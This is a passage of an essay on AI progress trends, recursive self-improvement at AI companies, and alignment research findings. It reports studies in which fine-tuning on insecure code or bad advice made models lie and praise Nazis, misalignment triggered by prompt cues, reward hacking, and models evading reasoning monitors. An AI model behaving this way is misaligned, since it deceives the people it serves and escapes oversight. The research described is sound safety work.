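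Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither had a substantial jump. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 data point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition.

Grace's other results suggest looking at separate abilities as well as overall progress. Trends in features of particular products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, averaged 4.6 jumps each, including doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for other measures. Jumps also often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace checked this only quickly, but if the pattern is real, people who have just seen a jump should expect further fast progress.

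### Twenty correct steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. The table shows how often a model completes the task at different levels of per-step accuracy. The last column gives the number of steps at which the model would succeed half the time.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Steps at which it succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 |
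| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |

Measured by completed tasks alone, the system goes from useless to competent between the second row and the fourth, but its share of correct steps rises just from 90 per cent to 99.

This calculation was central to an argument about "emergent abilities" in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On arithmetic problems, for example, scores stayed close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

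Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the sudden changes came from the way researchers scored the answers. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gives no credit unless the whole answer matches exactly. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 models partial credit for sums that were nearly right, the models improved gradually with size. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

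Wei and colleagues had already mentioned that exact matching could hide gradual improvement, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The scoring rule also may not explain every apparent jump in ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predict text. On some tasks, even with a continuous score, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain threshold.

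Schaeffer and his co-authors explained many of the graphs well, but a sudden change can still surprise people in practice. A nearly correct answer to a sum is no use to someone who needs the right one. A program or an attempt to break into a computer may likewise achieve nothing if only nine steps out of ten are correct. All-or-nothing scoring is right for these tasks. Partial credit gives a warning only if somebody has worked out beforehand which steps matter and is measuring them.

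The table also assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected. A model that corrects its own mistakes could do far better on a long task than its accuracy on each step suggests, so its makers would need to measure that ability too.

### AI's record up to late 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. From GPT-5 to Astra it grew at nearly the same rate, about 16 points a year. The index therefore shows one large change of speed, but no sudden jump like the one Djoser's pyramid made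 in the height of buildings.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures something like the last column of the table. Its "50 per cent time horizon" is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If each task were a chain of steps like the one above, every halving of the error rate would roughly double the horizon. Models could therefore get steadily more reliable at single steps while the length of the tasks they can manage grows exponentially.

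METR used to estimate that horizons doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. After the organisation updated its tests in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year. The essay attributes this to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of their computing. A company can increase reinforcement learning fiftyfold by raising it from 1 to 50 per cent of its computing budget, but it can't repeat that increase by shifting more of the same budget.

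This prediction is hard to check because the test can no longer reliably measure the most capable models. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least" 16 hours, and considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which cut recent models' values by up to 20 per cent. The horizon is also measured at a 50 per cent success rate, which is far too low for many jobs, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a company can leave the model alone for 12 hours.

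Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looked abrupt. The test puts an AI in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says people can solve every environment. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. Astra got that score with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. With a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing context, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day.

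Nobody can say how many years of progress this was, because ARC-AGI-3 was new and had no earlier trend to compare against. Its scores may also depend on long chains of correct decisions, which would exaggerate a gradual improvement. But the results from the two harnesses show that part of a jump can come from outside the model, with no further training. Developers who test a model with one set of tools may therefore underestimate what it can do with another.

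Each camp expected part of what has happened. Progress has been smooth overall, as builders hoped, and there have been plenty of intermediate systems to study. But scores on one test rose from near zero to more than half in under six months.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If Good and Yudkowsky were right about feedback, progress should get faster as AI does more of the research. The best outside evidence on this is probably METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's own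 version of Epoch's index.

METR was confident that Anthropic had not accelerated by increasing its training computation faster than before. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thought these could not explain why it had lasted. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help, and AI accounts for a bit over a third of its current progress. METR's range for the overall acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, is wider than the one for the test scores.

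Epoch's index shows no comparable acceleration in 2026. One reason may be that METR saw three recent models that Anthropic had not released, all better than anything available to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that you can still argue from public models alone that there was one step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of speed, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Another reason may be that Epoch follows the best model from any company, while METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so a speedup at Anthropic might not appear in Epoch's index.

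If companies keep several generations of models to themselves, outsiders may also see a jump where the companies saw small steps. Narayanan and Kapoor's case relies on society responding when products appear, and society would then have less warning than the companies.

METR's conclusion about the cause is difficult to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what drove the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and risk giving other companies "a roadmap". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

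Salvaggio (2026) is more suspicious in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, noting that METR has close ties to the industry and that its report came out shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market launch at a hoped-for value of $1.4 trillion. Investors would presumably welcome being told that a company's product is building its own successor. This is a reason for caution about the 80 per cent figure, which outsiders have to take largely on trust. It is a weaker objection to the 1.9 figure, which is based on test scores, although these are Anthropic's own.

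METR's argument from elimination is also incomplete. By Epoch's estimate, progress had already sped up by a similar proportion in 2024, when AI did much less of the research, and that acceleration lasted too. Something other than AI labour must have caused most of it, and the switch to reasoning models is an obvious candidate. METR may have had good reasons to rule out a similar cause in 2025, but if so, they are probably redacted.

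A doubling in the speed of AI progress does not establish that it will keep accelerating. If a feedback loop is driving progress, a graph of capability should keep bending upwards. Rodriguez describes a line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. That single bend could be the start of a feedback loop or the result of a one-off improvement, and another year or two of data would help to tell which. METR thought AI's share of the acceleration was growing and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, which favours a feedback loop.

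The figures for individual researchers are even harder to interpret. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were accurate, it would be odd for overall progress only to double. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that this could happen because AI speeds up only the research work. It doesn't directly supply more chips or data, and each gain takes more work as researchers use up the easiest ideas. Research work would therefore have to become much more than twice as fast for overall progress to double.

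Linch treats this as a sign of how much AI already contributes. But it also means most of the extra work is not producing extra progress, which is roughly what Hanson or Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. People are also poor judges of their own productivity, so the true figure may be much lower than 12.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. (An agent here is an AI that carries out a task over many steps, and a workday is eight hours.) Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but they had more computing power too. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with these numbers, since the tasks hardest to automate become bottlenecks.

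A follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives success rates. From March to October, agents went from completing an estimated 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks to 46 per cent. On four-to-eight-hour tasks they went from 13 per cent to 35. So they improved quickly and still failed at about two out of three of the longer tasks. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would trade to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff in a separate question. That is a lot to give up, but anyone who was really 12 times as productive with agents should be willing to give up more. (The two companies' staff use different tools, so the comparison is only rough.)

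Whether all this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. The *Technical primer*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, uses the term for full automation, with no human intervention needed. That has not happened at either company. Linch includes partial automation and thinks the process has reached its "early-to-middle stages". Either way, AI now does a substantial part of the work of building AI. It is unclear whether each improvement produces a larger one, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. AISI's researchers say there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

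### Date, speed and particular abilities

Forecasters couldn't predict the date of AGI even from a perfectly smooth index, because nobody knows which score corresponds to AGI. If Epoch's index keeps rising by 15 points a year, it will reach about 182 in September 2027. Replacing a human scientist might take a score of 182 or one of 250.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive therefore vary widely. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. A month later, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was October 2032. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since the institute's definition requires AI to beat the best professionals in almost every mainly non-physical job. But the institute says recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

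People have done better with narrower goals. In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it later reported doing so on time. By "intern" it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose the definition and did the measuring, so this is only modest evidence that AI is coming from an engineering programme whose managers have some idea of what the next year's work will produce. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

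The speed of AI progress has surprised even specialists. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz calculates that the acceleration was several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers had considered wildly fast. However, people talk more about forecasts after a surprise than after an uneventful year, so these examples may make forecasters look worse than they are.

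Anthropic had also tried to set itself a warning signal by committing to specific safety measures once AI sped up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

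This situation is much better than the one Yudkowsky described in his fire alarm essay. Anthropic chose a signal in advance, collected the relevant data, and let outsiders examine it. But the outsiders published their doubts in November, almost four months after the date in question. If progress becomes much faster, a four-month delay could span a whole generation of models. AISI's primer warns that acceleration could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities and test safeguards.

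Particular abilities are the hardest to predict. OpenAI's October figures vary widely across tasks that might look equally technical to an outsider. Agents succeeded on their own 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A safety researcher who saw only the average would miss most of what they need to know. Pachocki says that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than those that are hard to measure, and that it gets harder to tell exactly how capable AI is as it overtakes people in more areas.

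The builders' plan depends heavily on this last kind of prediction. Before they experiment on a model, its makers need to know whether it can do anything seriously dangerous, and they can't learn that from its average score. They can test for specific abilities, but the tests have to get harder as models improve. METR ran short of long enough tasks in the same year that progress at Anthropic appears to have doubled in speed.

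## Has building AI taught us about values and cognition?

Having many intermediate systems helps the builders' plan only if people learn from them. Goertzel hoped to learn about machine ethics from artificial toddlers, and in the Muehlhauser and Wang dialogue, Wang hoped to learn about it from "baby AGIs". Researchers have now studied language models for years, so we can check some of what the builders and theorists said in 2013 about machine values.

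### "Reality bites back"

In MIRI's published transcript of the 2013 meeting, Steinhardt asks Yudkowsky why an AI's values should be more fragile than its beliefs. Yudkowsky answers that "with beliefs, reality bites back". An AI that believes things fall upwards will make bad predictions, which the healthy parts of the system can detect. But if a tenth of its values change, the system can't use the other nine-tenths to detect the error, because no observation contradicts a goal.

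Steinhardt thought designers could get round this with a "meta-utility function", a rule that tells an AI how to find out what to value. With the right rule, the AI would learn values much as it learns facts, and a fault that spoiled one kind of learning could spoil the other. Yudkowsky agreed that a Friendly AI would need such a rule, but thought getting it right was only 10 per cent of the work. The other 90 per cent was building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working as the AI improved itself.

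He also said that if he saw a gradual commercial path to CEV, his proposed goal for a Friendly AI, he would move it "off to the side" and expect companies to work it out. (He added that it was already more or less off to the side because it was too difficult.) But he expected commercial AIs to "stay well below human levels of abstraction". He could believe that, before the end of the world, software would detect that you were changing "Fred" to "George" in one variable name after another and offer to finish the job. He was much less sure that a program without prior knowledge of video games could watch someone play *Super Mario Bros.* and work out that the player wanted to survive.

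Steinhardt thought that an AI trying to predict people would distinguish between their reasons for agreeing to something, such as careful thought, an emotional appeal, or someone having "zapped their cerebral cortex". One of the perhaps thousand concepts it formed this way would be what a person actually wants. The AI might not treat this concept differently from the others, so the hard part would be connecting it to the AI's behavior.

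Yudkowsky doubted that an AI would form that concept. His example was prospect theory, in which losses hurt people more than equal gains please them. An AI whose only goal is making paperclips would need to know this to manipulate people, but it would have no reason to work out what they would choose without this bias. Amodei thought an AI that dealt with people for a long time might need to understand the difference between a crack addict's life and a fulfilled one. Yudkowsky answered that it could predict both people in detail without ever making that distinction.

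### How the 2013 predictions turned out

Steinhardt was right about the concepts. A language model learns by predicting text, and human writing is full of people praising, blaming and regretting things. A model that hasn't learned what people value will predict that writing badly, so training corrects its knowledge of values as it corrects its other beliefs. A chatbot can explain prospect theory and suggest what someone might choose without the biases the theory describes, because people have written about the question.

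Yudkowsky's forecast about commercial AI was poor, since companies were selling systems that could discuss abstract ideas in ordinary language long before anyone had built a superintelligence. He had also thought that a question-answering AI with no goals, if possible at all, might take fifty years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. According to Steinhardt, Yudkowsky believed that a system could not understand English as people do without also acquiring goals, whereas Amodei found it plausible that people would build one that simply answered questions. GPT-4 was fairly close to what Amodei had in mind, since it could discuss almost anything but complete only very short tasks by itself. Companies have since trained models to pursue goals for hours, so question-answering systems turned out to be a stage in the development of agents.

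Yudkowsky's distinction between beliefs and values still holds. A model that has read about confidence tricks knows how to warn people about fraud and how to commit it, and learning to predict text doesn't determine which it will do. A model can know what people value without acting on that knowledge, and it can act on it in familiar cases but not in new ones. People often treat evidence that a model has this knowledge, or that it behaves well in familiar cases, as evidence of how it will behave in new ones.

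### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger more optimistic. His argument was about what MIRI called value identification, which means having a function people can consult to tell good outcomes from bad ones. He was not claiming that the three had expected AI to misunderstand human values. An AI might understand values perfectly and still be useless for value identification, because it might lie or stay silent. But people could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and usually get a reasonable answer. Barnett thought the model was probably on its way to judging outcomes about as well as an ordinary person.

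He recalled two stories from MIRI. In one, by Yudkowsky, you wish for your mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In the other, which Soares took from the film *Fantasia* for a 2017 talk, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares had called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI. Barnett answered that language models usually do what people mean, even when that differs from what they literally asked for.

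Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He wrote that an AI's preferences are separate from its predictions and much harder to shape. He had stressed the complexity of human wishes because it makes the already shaky job of putting them into an AI's preferences harder and more dangerous. Another commenter pointed out that a short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks that solves any of the alignment problem. A third objected that a stranger on the phone lacks context and is slower than the AI, while a language model's knowledge of values is already inside the system that makes the decision. This seems right, but a system that has this knowledge doesn't necessarily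 base its decisions on it.

In the MIRI transcript from 2013, ten years before this argument, Yudkowsky said that "Model of the world failures are not what I'm afraid of", so his reply to Barnett was not hindsight. But he also expected commercial AI to lack human-level concepts, so people would have had no good model of human values to consult until very late. Barnett quotes Bensinger acknowledging that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted such good language abilities so early. One obstacle therefore turned out to be smaller than MIRI had expected, although MIRI had never considered it the biggest.

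A commenter on Barnett's side asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't have them. Its good behaviour doesn't settle the question. Vojta Kovarik suggested granting that language models do care about people's preferences, and asking whether powerful AIs would care about them robustly. That would require the AIs to have no competing aims, to want more than human approval, and to keep caring under much stronger optimisation. He said he would change his mind if, for example, developers could make models impossible to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training) without adding filters, which both sides could test.

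### Training from human feedback

In 2013, Amodei sketched a way to keep an AI close to human values without first writing them down. The AI would explain its output, and people would tell it whether the steps made sense, so it would keep receiving information about what they value. Yudkowsky replied to plans that relied on keeping people in the loop, "You're doomed, it will manipulate you". Steinhardt objected more mildly that "use humans to supervise the AI" was not yet a concrete plan.

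Companies now have a concrete plan, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It starts with a model that has learned to predict text. People look at pairs of its answers and choose the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that fits those choices. In the usual version, the chance that people will prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

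where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If A leads by one point, it is 73 per cent, and if it leads by two, 88. The original model then writes many new answers, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that score well.

The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it begins with much of what that model has learned about people. This method uses a concept the AI formed by predicting people to shape what the AI does, which is roughly the connection Steinhardt thought was missing. He was also right that companies would have an incentive to develop methods like this.

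But training on human ratings is not quite a commercial path to CEV, because the ratings show what people approve of after a short look. If a confident, false answer fools its raters, the reward model learns to score such answers highly. Yudkowsky had warned about this kind of problem in 2013.

### Training from a written constitution

Developers can also write down the principles they want a model to follow and have another AI do most of the judging. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a research version of this kind of training:

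1. Claude Opus 4.6 writes documents that describe the constitution's rules in various settings, and the model trains on them.
2. Claude Opus 4.8 writes questions to which one of the rules applies. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, answers them with the constitution in front of it and an instruction to consider it. Researchers keep only the answers and reasoning that follow the rules, and remove the constitution from the prompts before training on them. The model learns to answer as if the constitution were still there.
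3. In 60 rounds of reinforcement learning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks the model's answers against the constitution. For each question, the model writes several answers, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

The training also includes mathematics and programming problems. A constitution has an advantage over ratings because it can require honesty even when people would rather hear something else. But the judge still has to detect dishonest answers.

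Developers have learned by trial and error which training examples carry over to new cases. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that researchers first trained models on examples of successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks, but the results generalised poorly to jailbreaks outside the training data. They then took principles from Claude's constitution, invented situations that tested each principle, and generated about 18,000 documents showing ethical behaviour in them. They hoped these broader examples would help a model resist attacks nobody had devised yet.

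Pachocki divides practical alignment training methods into two classes. The first rewards a model for following a specification or constitution while it learns to achieve goals. He says this can be very effective on average but brittle, because it depends on the situations that the training covers. The second is meant to bring out good patterns that the model learned from the text it was first trained on. He worries that if developers then train the model hard enough on difficult objectives, it will learn motivated reasoning, "bending" its aligned-seeming thoughts to reach the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

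Both methods can therefore give a model corrective feedback on its values, but only in cases that a person or an AI checks. The model's behaviour in other cases depends on how it generalises, which has sometimes surprised researchers.

### Six thousand examples of insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered what they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. The researchers fine-tuned finished models, or gave them extra training, on requests for help with Python programming. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

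Training on only about 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to produce emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the effect largely disappeared when users in the training data said they wanted the same code for a security course. The effect of the flawed code thus depended heavily on whether providing it looked like betraying the user or teaching them.

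Researchers usually measure the effect by asking open-ended questions and having another model grade the answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses 56 questions, and two GPT-4o judges rate each answer from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. The researchers discard answers that score below 50 for coherence and count the rest as misaligned if they score below 30 for alignment. An answer that scores 35 for alignment counts as aligned, so a model could get noticeably worse without raising its rate of misalignment.

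*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) later reported similar results when researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in other fields instead of insecure code. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. A developer who removed only the most blatant errors from training data could therefore leave in the more damaging ones.

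*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that emergent misalignment appears in several families and sizes of model, even when fine-tuning adjusts the model only very slightly. But it warns that ordinary safety scores can mix different kinds of bad behaviour. A model trained on bad medical advice may give more of it, which is narrow learning, or may have given some bad answers before the training. Bad behaviour is emergent only if it is both new and outside the training subject. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found much more misalignment on some questions than on others.

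### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

A developer's training data would normally contain far more good examples than bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues therefore mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models the usual questions, then repeated the questions with an instruction to fill in a code template and format the answer as a Python string. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

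| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | Usual questions | Same questions, coding format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The models had learned from the good examples to behave well in ordinary conversation, but the bad behaviour returned when something in the prompt resembled the insecure code. Even with only 5 per cent insecure code in the training mix, models gave some misaligned answers in the coding format. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

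They also trained models on recipes, some of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. A GPT-4o model whose training data contained 20 per cent poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to eight ordinary questions, each answered 100 times. It answered normally when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

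This is a small, real case of the problem Yudkowsky described in 2013, when he said he trusted a statistical guarantee only for cases like those already tested. If 800 independent answers include no misaligned ones, standard statistics gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.4 per cent. That bound may well be right for questions about road trips, but it doesn't apply to questions about fishing trips. A tester who doesn't know about the fish recipes has little reason to ask about fishing.

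Several apparent cures for misalignment worked on the usual tests but could fail when prompts resembled the training. When models trained on insecure code were then trained on as many as 10,000 examples of good conversation, prompts that resembled the code could still bring out misalignment. In another method, inoculation prompting, researchers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is allowed, so that it learns less about its own character from that behaviour. Sentences that resembled the inoculation prompt could then trigger misalignment, even if they meant the opposite. In the original experiment's control, GPT-4.1 also showed significant misalignment when the researchers added cues from the security-course training to the test questions.

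Dubiński and colleagues say these experiments were small and artificial, and the treatments reduced misalignment overall. Training that included the model's reasoning, or that used answers the model had written itself, also left less conditional misalignment, and both are closer to what companies do.

Neither side in 2013 had predicted quite this result. Yudkowsky feared that if a tenth of an AI's values changed, the other nine-tenths would stay the same. In these models, changing a small part often changed much of the rest. This is harmful when a model learns something bad, but it can make the damage easier to see, and good lessons may spread too.

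It also supports Karnofsky's view that the right laboratory is one where people can "poke" an AI. The researchers found emergent misalignment by experimenting on real models, and it is hard to see how anyone could have derived it from a theory of ideal agents. But they also learned that passing the usual tests can mean less than it seems, which is much closer to what the theorists had been saying.

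### Do good lessons spread?

There is some evidence that training a model to avoid some kinds of harm also makes it less likely to cause others. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on answers that followed a constitution, after removing every example in one category of harm. They then collected five answers to each prompt in that category and compared them with the original model's. The fine-tuned model gave significantly fewer harmful answers.

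The experiment also compared constitutions based on different ethical perspectives. Their ranking could change as the test prompts became less like the training examples. A developer who chose the constitution that did best in familiar cases, which are the easiest to test, might therefore choose the wrong one for unfamiliar cases.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports a similar success with reinforcement learning. Researchers rewarded beneficial traits, and the good behaviour carried over to other subjects, other tests and prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. If this holds for the most capable models, builders could teach good character without anticipating every situation.

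But a model that has learned to behave well may be just as easy to corrupt. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research in which later fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining, the original training on text, lasted much better. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether teaching good behaviour during pretraining would protect a model, using four models with different pretraining data. Some, including one trained on extra text about well-behaved AI, were much less misaligned at first. But after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports, all four became misaligned and gave comparably extreme answers. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents doesn't protect a model against the misalignment that comes from reward hacking, getting a high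 score without doing the intended task.

Researchers have therefore learned how to improve a model's values and how to damage them. They know a fair amount about when each change spreads, but they are less sure why. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) describes several competing explanations of emergent misalignment. Supporters of these explanations had tested them on different models and data, so nobody could compare them fairly.

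### Looking inside a model

Interpretability offers a more direct way to find out why. When a model processes a prompt, each layer of its network passes a long list of numbers to the next. Researchers can treat this list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions that correlate with recognisable behaviour. They can then remove one of these directions and see whether the behaviour changes. If *h* is the list and *v* is an arrow of length 1 in the chosen direction, they replace *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*. In two dimensions, for example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

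*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* applied this method to the insecure-code problem. The researchers found a small group of directions, a "subspace", that fine-tuning on four unrelated subjects had in common and that was in the model before any of the fine-tuning. When they removed it from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When they added it to a model that had received no bad training, the model behaved worse the more they added, with misalignment reaching 45.4 per cent.

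When removing something prevents a behaviour and adding it produces the behaviour, that is strong evidence of cause and effect. The result also helps explain how a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour so much. The original model's training text presumably included plenty of villains and liars, so fine-tuning only had to push the model towards a character it had already learned. The knowledge of human values that Barnett found reassuring comes from the same text.

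A plausible remedy can easily fail. Removing the same subspace from the changes that training makes to the model's parameters left misalignment at 26.6 per cent, and editing the parameters after training did not remove the tendency either. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment, although one might expect dilution to reduce it.

Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question before harmful fine-tuning. They could predict from these recordings how well aligned its answers to different questions would be after the fine-tuning. If the method works more widely, developers could look for likely problems before they fine-tune a model.

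Nobody can give a meaningful percentage for how much of a model's behaviour interpretability leaves unexplained, because there is no agreed way to count behaviours. Amodei's figures for Claude 3 Sonnet count catalogued concepts rather than explained behaviour, and they rest partly on a guess. The persona experiment explains a good deal about one kind of misbehaviour, but it does not explain how a model plans research or decides that an instruction doesn't apply. It also doesn't establish that every harmful tendency has a small, separate subspace that researchers can remove.

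### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers can also read what a model writes while it works on a problem, which is easier than interpreting its internal activity. In the 2023 discussion of Barnett's post, one commenter suggested using text as a bottleneck to force a system to "think out loud" where people could follow it. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that deep learning was very bad news for alignment because it is so opaque, but that language models were a small piece of good news because human sentences might play a central part in their thinking.

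Pachocki writes that monitoring this reasoning became OpenAI's main way of checking what its models have learned. The company tries to reward a model for its results without grading the reasoning that leads to them. The model then has no direct incentive from training to hide a bad intention in its reasoning. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the reasoning from users, mainly so that the company would not come under pressure to supervise it. (It also wanted to make the model harder to copy.)

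In September 2026, Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing". He gave several reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are getting better at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do more without writing any reasoning down, which leaves less to read.

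He doesn't publish the evaluations behind this, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the method is getting worse. But a company has little to gain by saying that its main safety check is becoming less reliable, so the claim is more believable than most of what companies report about themselves. If he is right, the modest good news from 2023 is becoming less significant.

Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to reverse some of the decline by training monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning, or by learning more about how different training objectives interact. He argues that without a satisfactory theory of generalisation, being able to check whether alignment methods work may matter even more than the methods themselves. He expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. That will happen only if developers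 choose to wait for that confidence, since a model can become more capable whether or not anyone can monitor it.

### Is understanding keeping up?

Epoch's Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons show how quickly AI is getting more capable, but there seems to be no comparable measure of how well people understand it. Counting the concepts researchers have catalogued inside models would be a poor substitute, because newer models may contain many more of them, and researchers could know thousands without being able to predict what a model will do.

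A better test would be to ask researchers to forecast how a training run will change a model's behaviour, particularly in unfamiliar situations, and then check their forecasts. If their forecasts improved each year, even as models became more capable, understanding would be keeping up with capability. Zhang and colleagues' predictions are a small step in that direction, but they concern a kind of misalignment that researchers already knew about, and unexpected kinds are a bigger worry.

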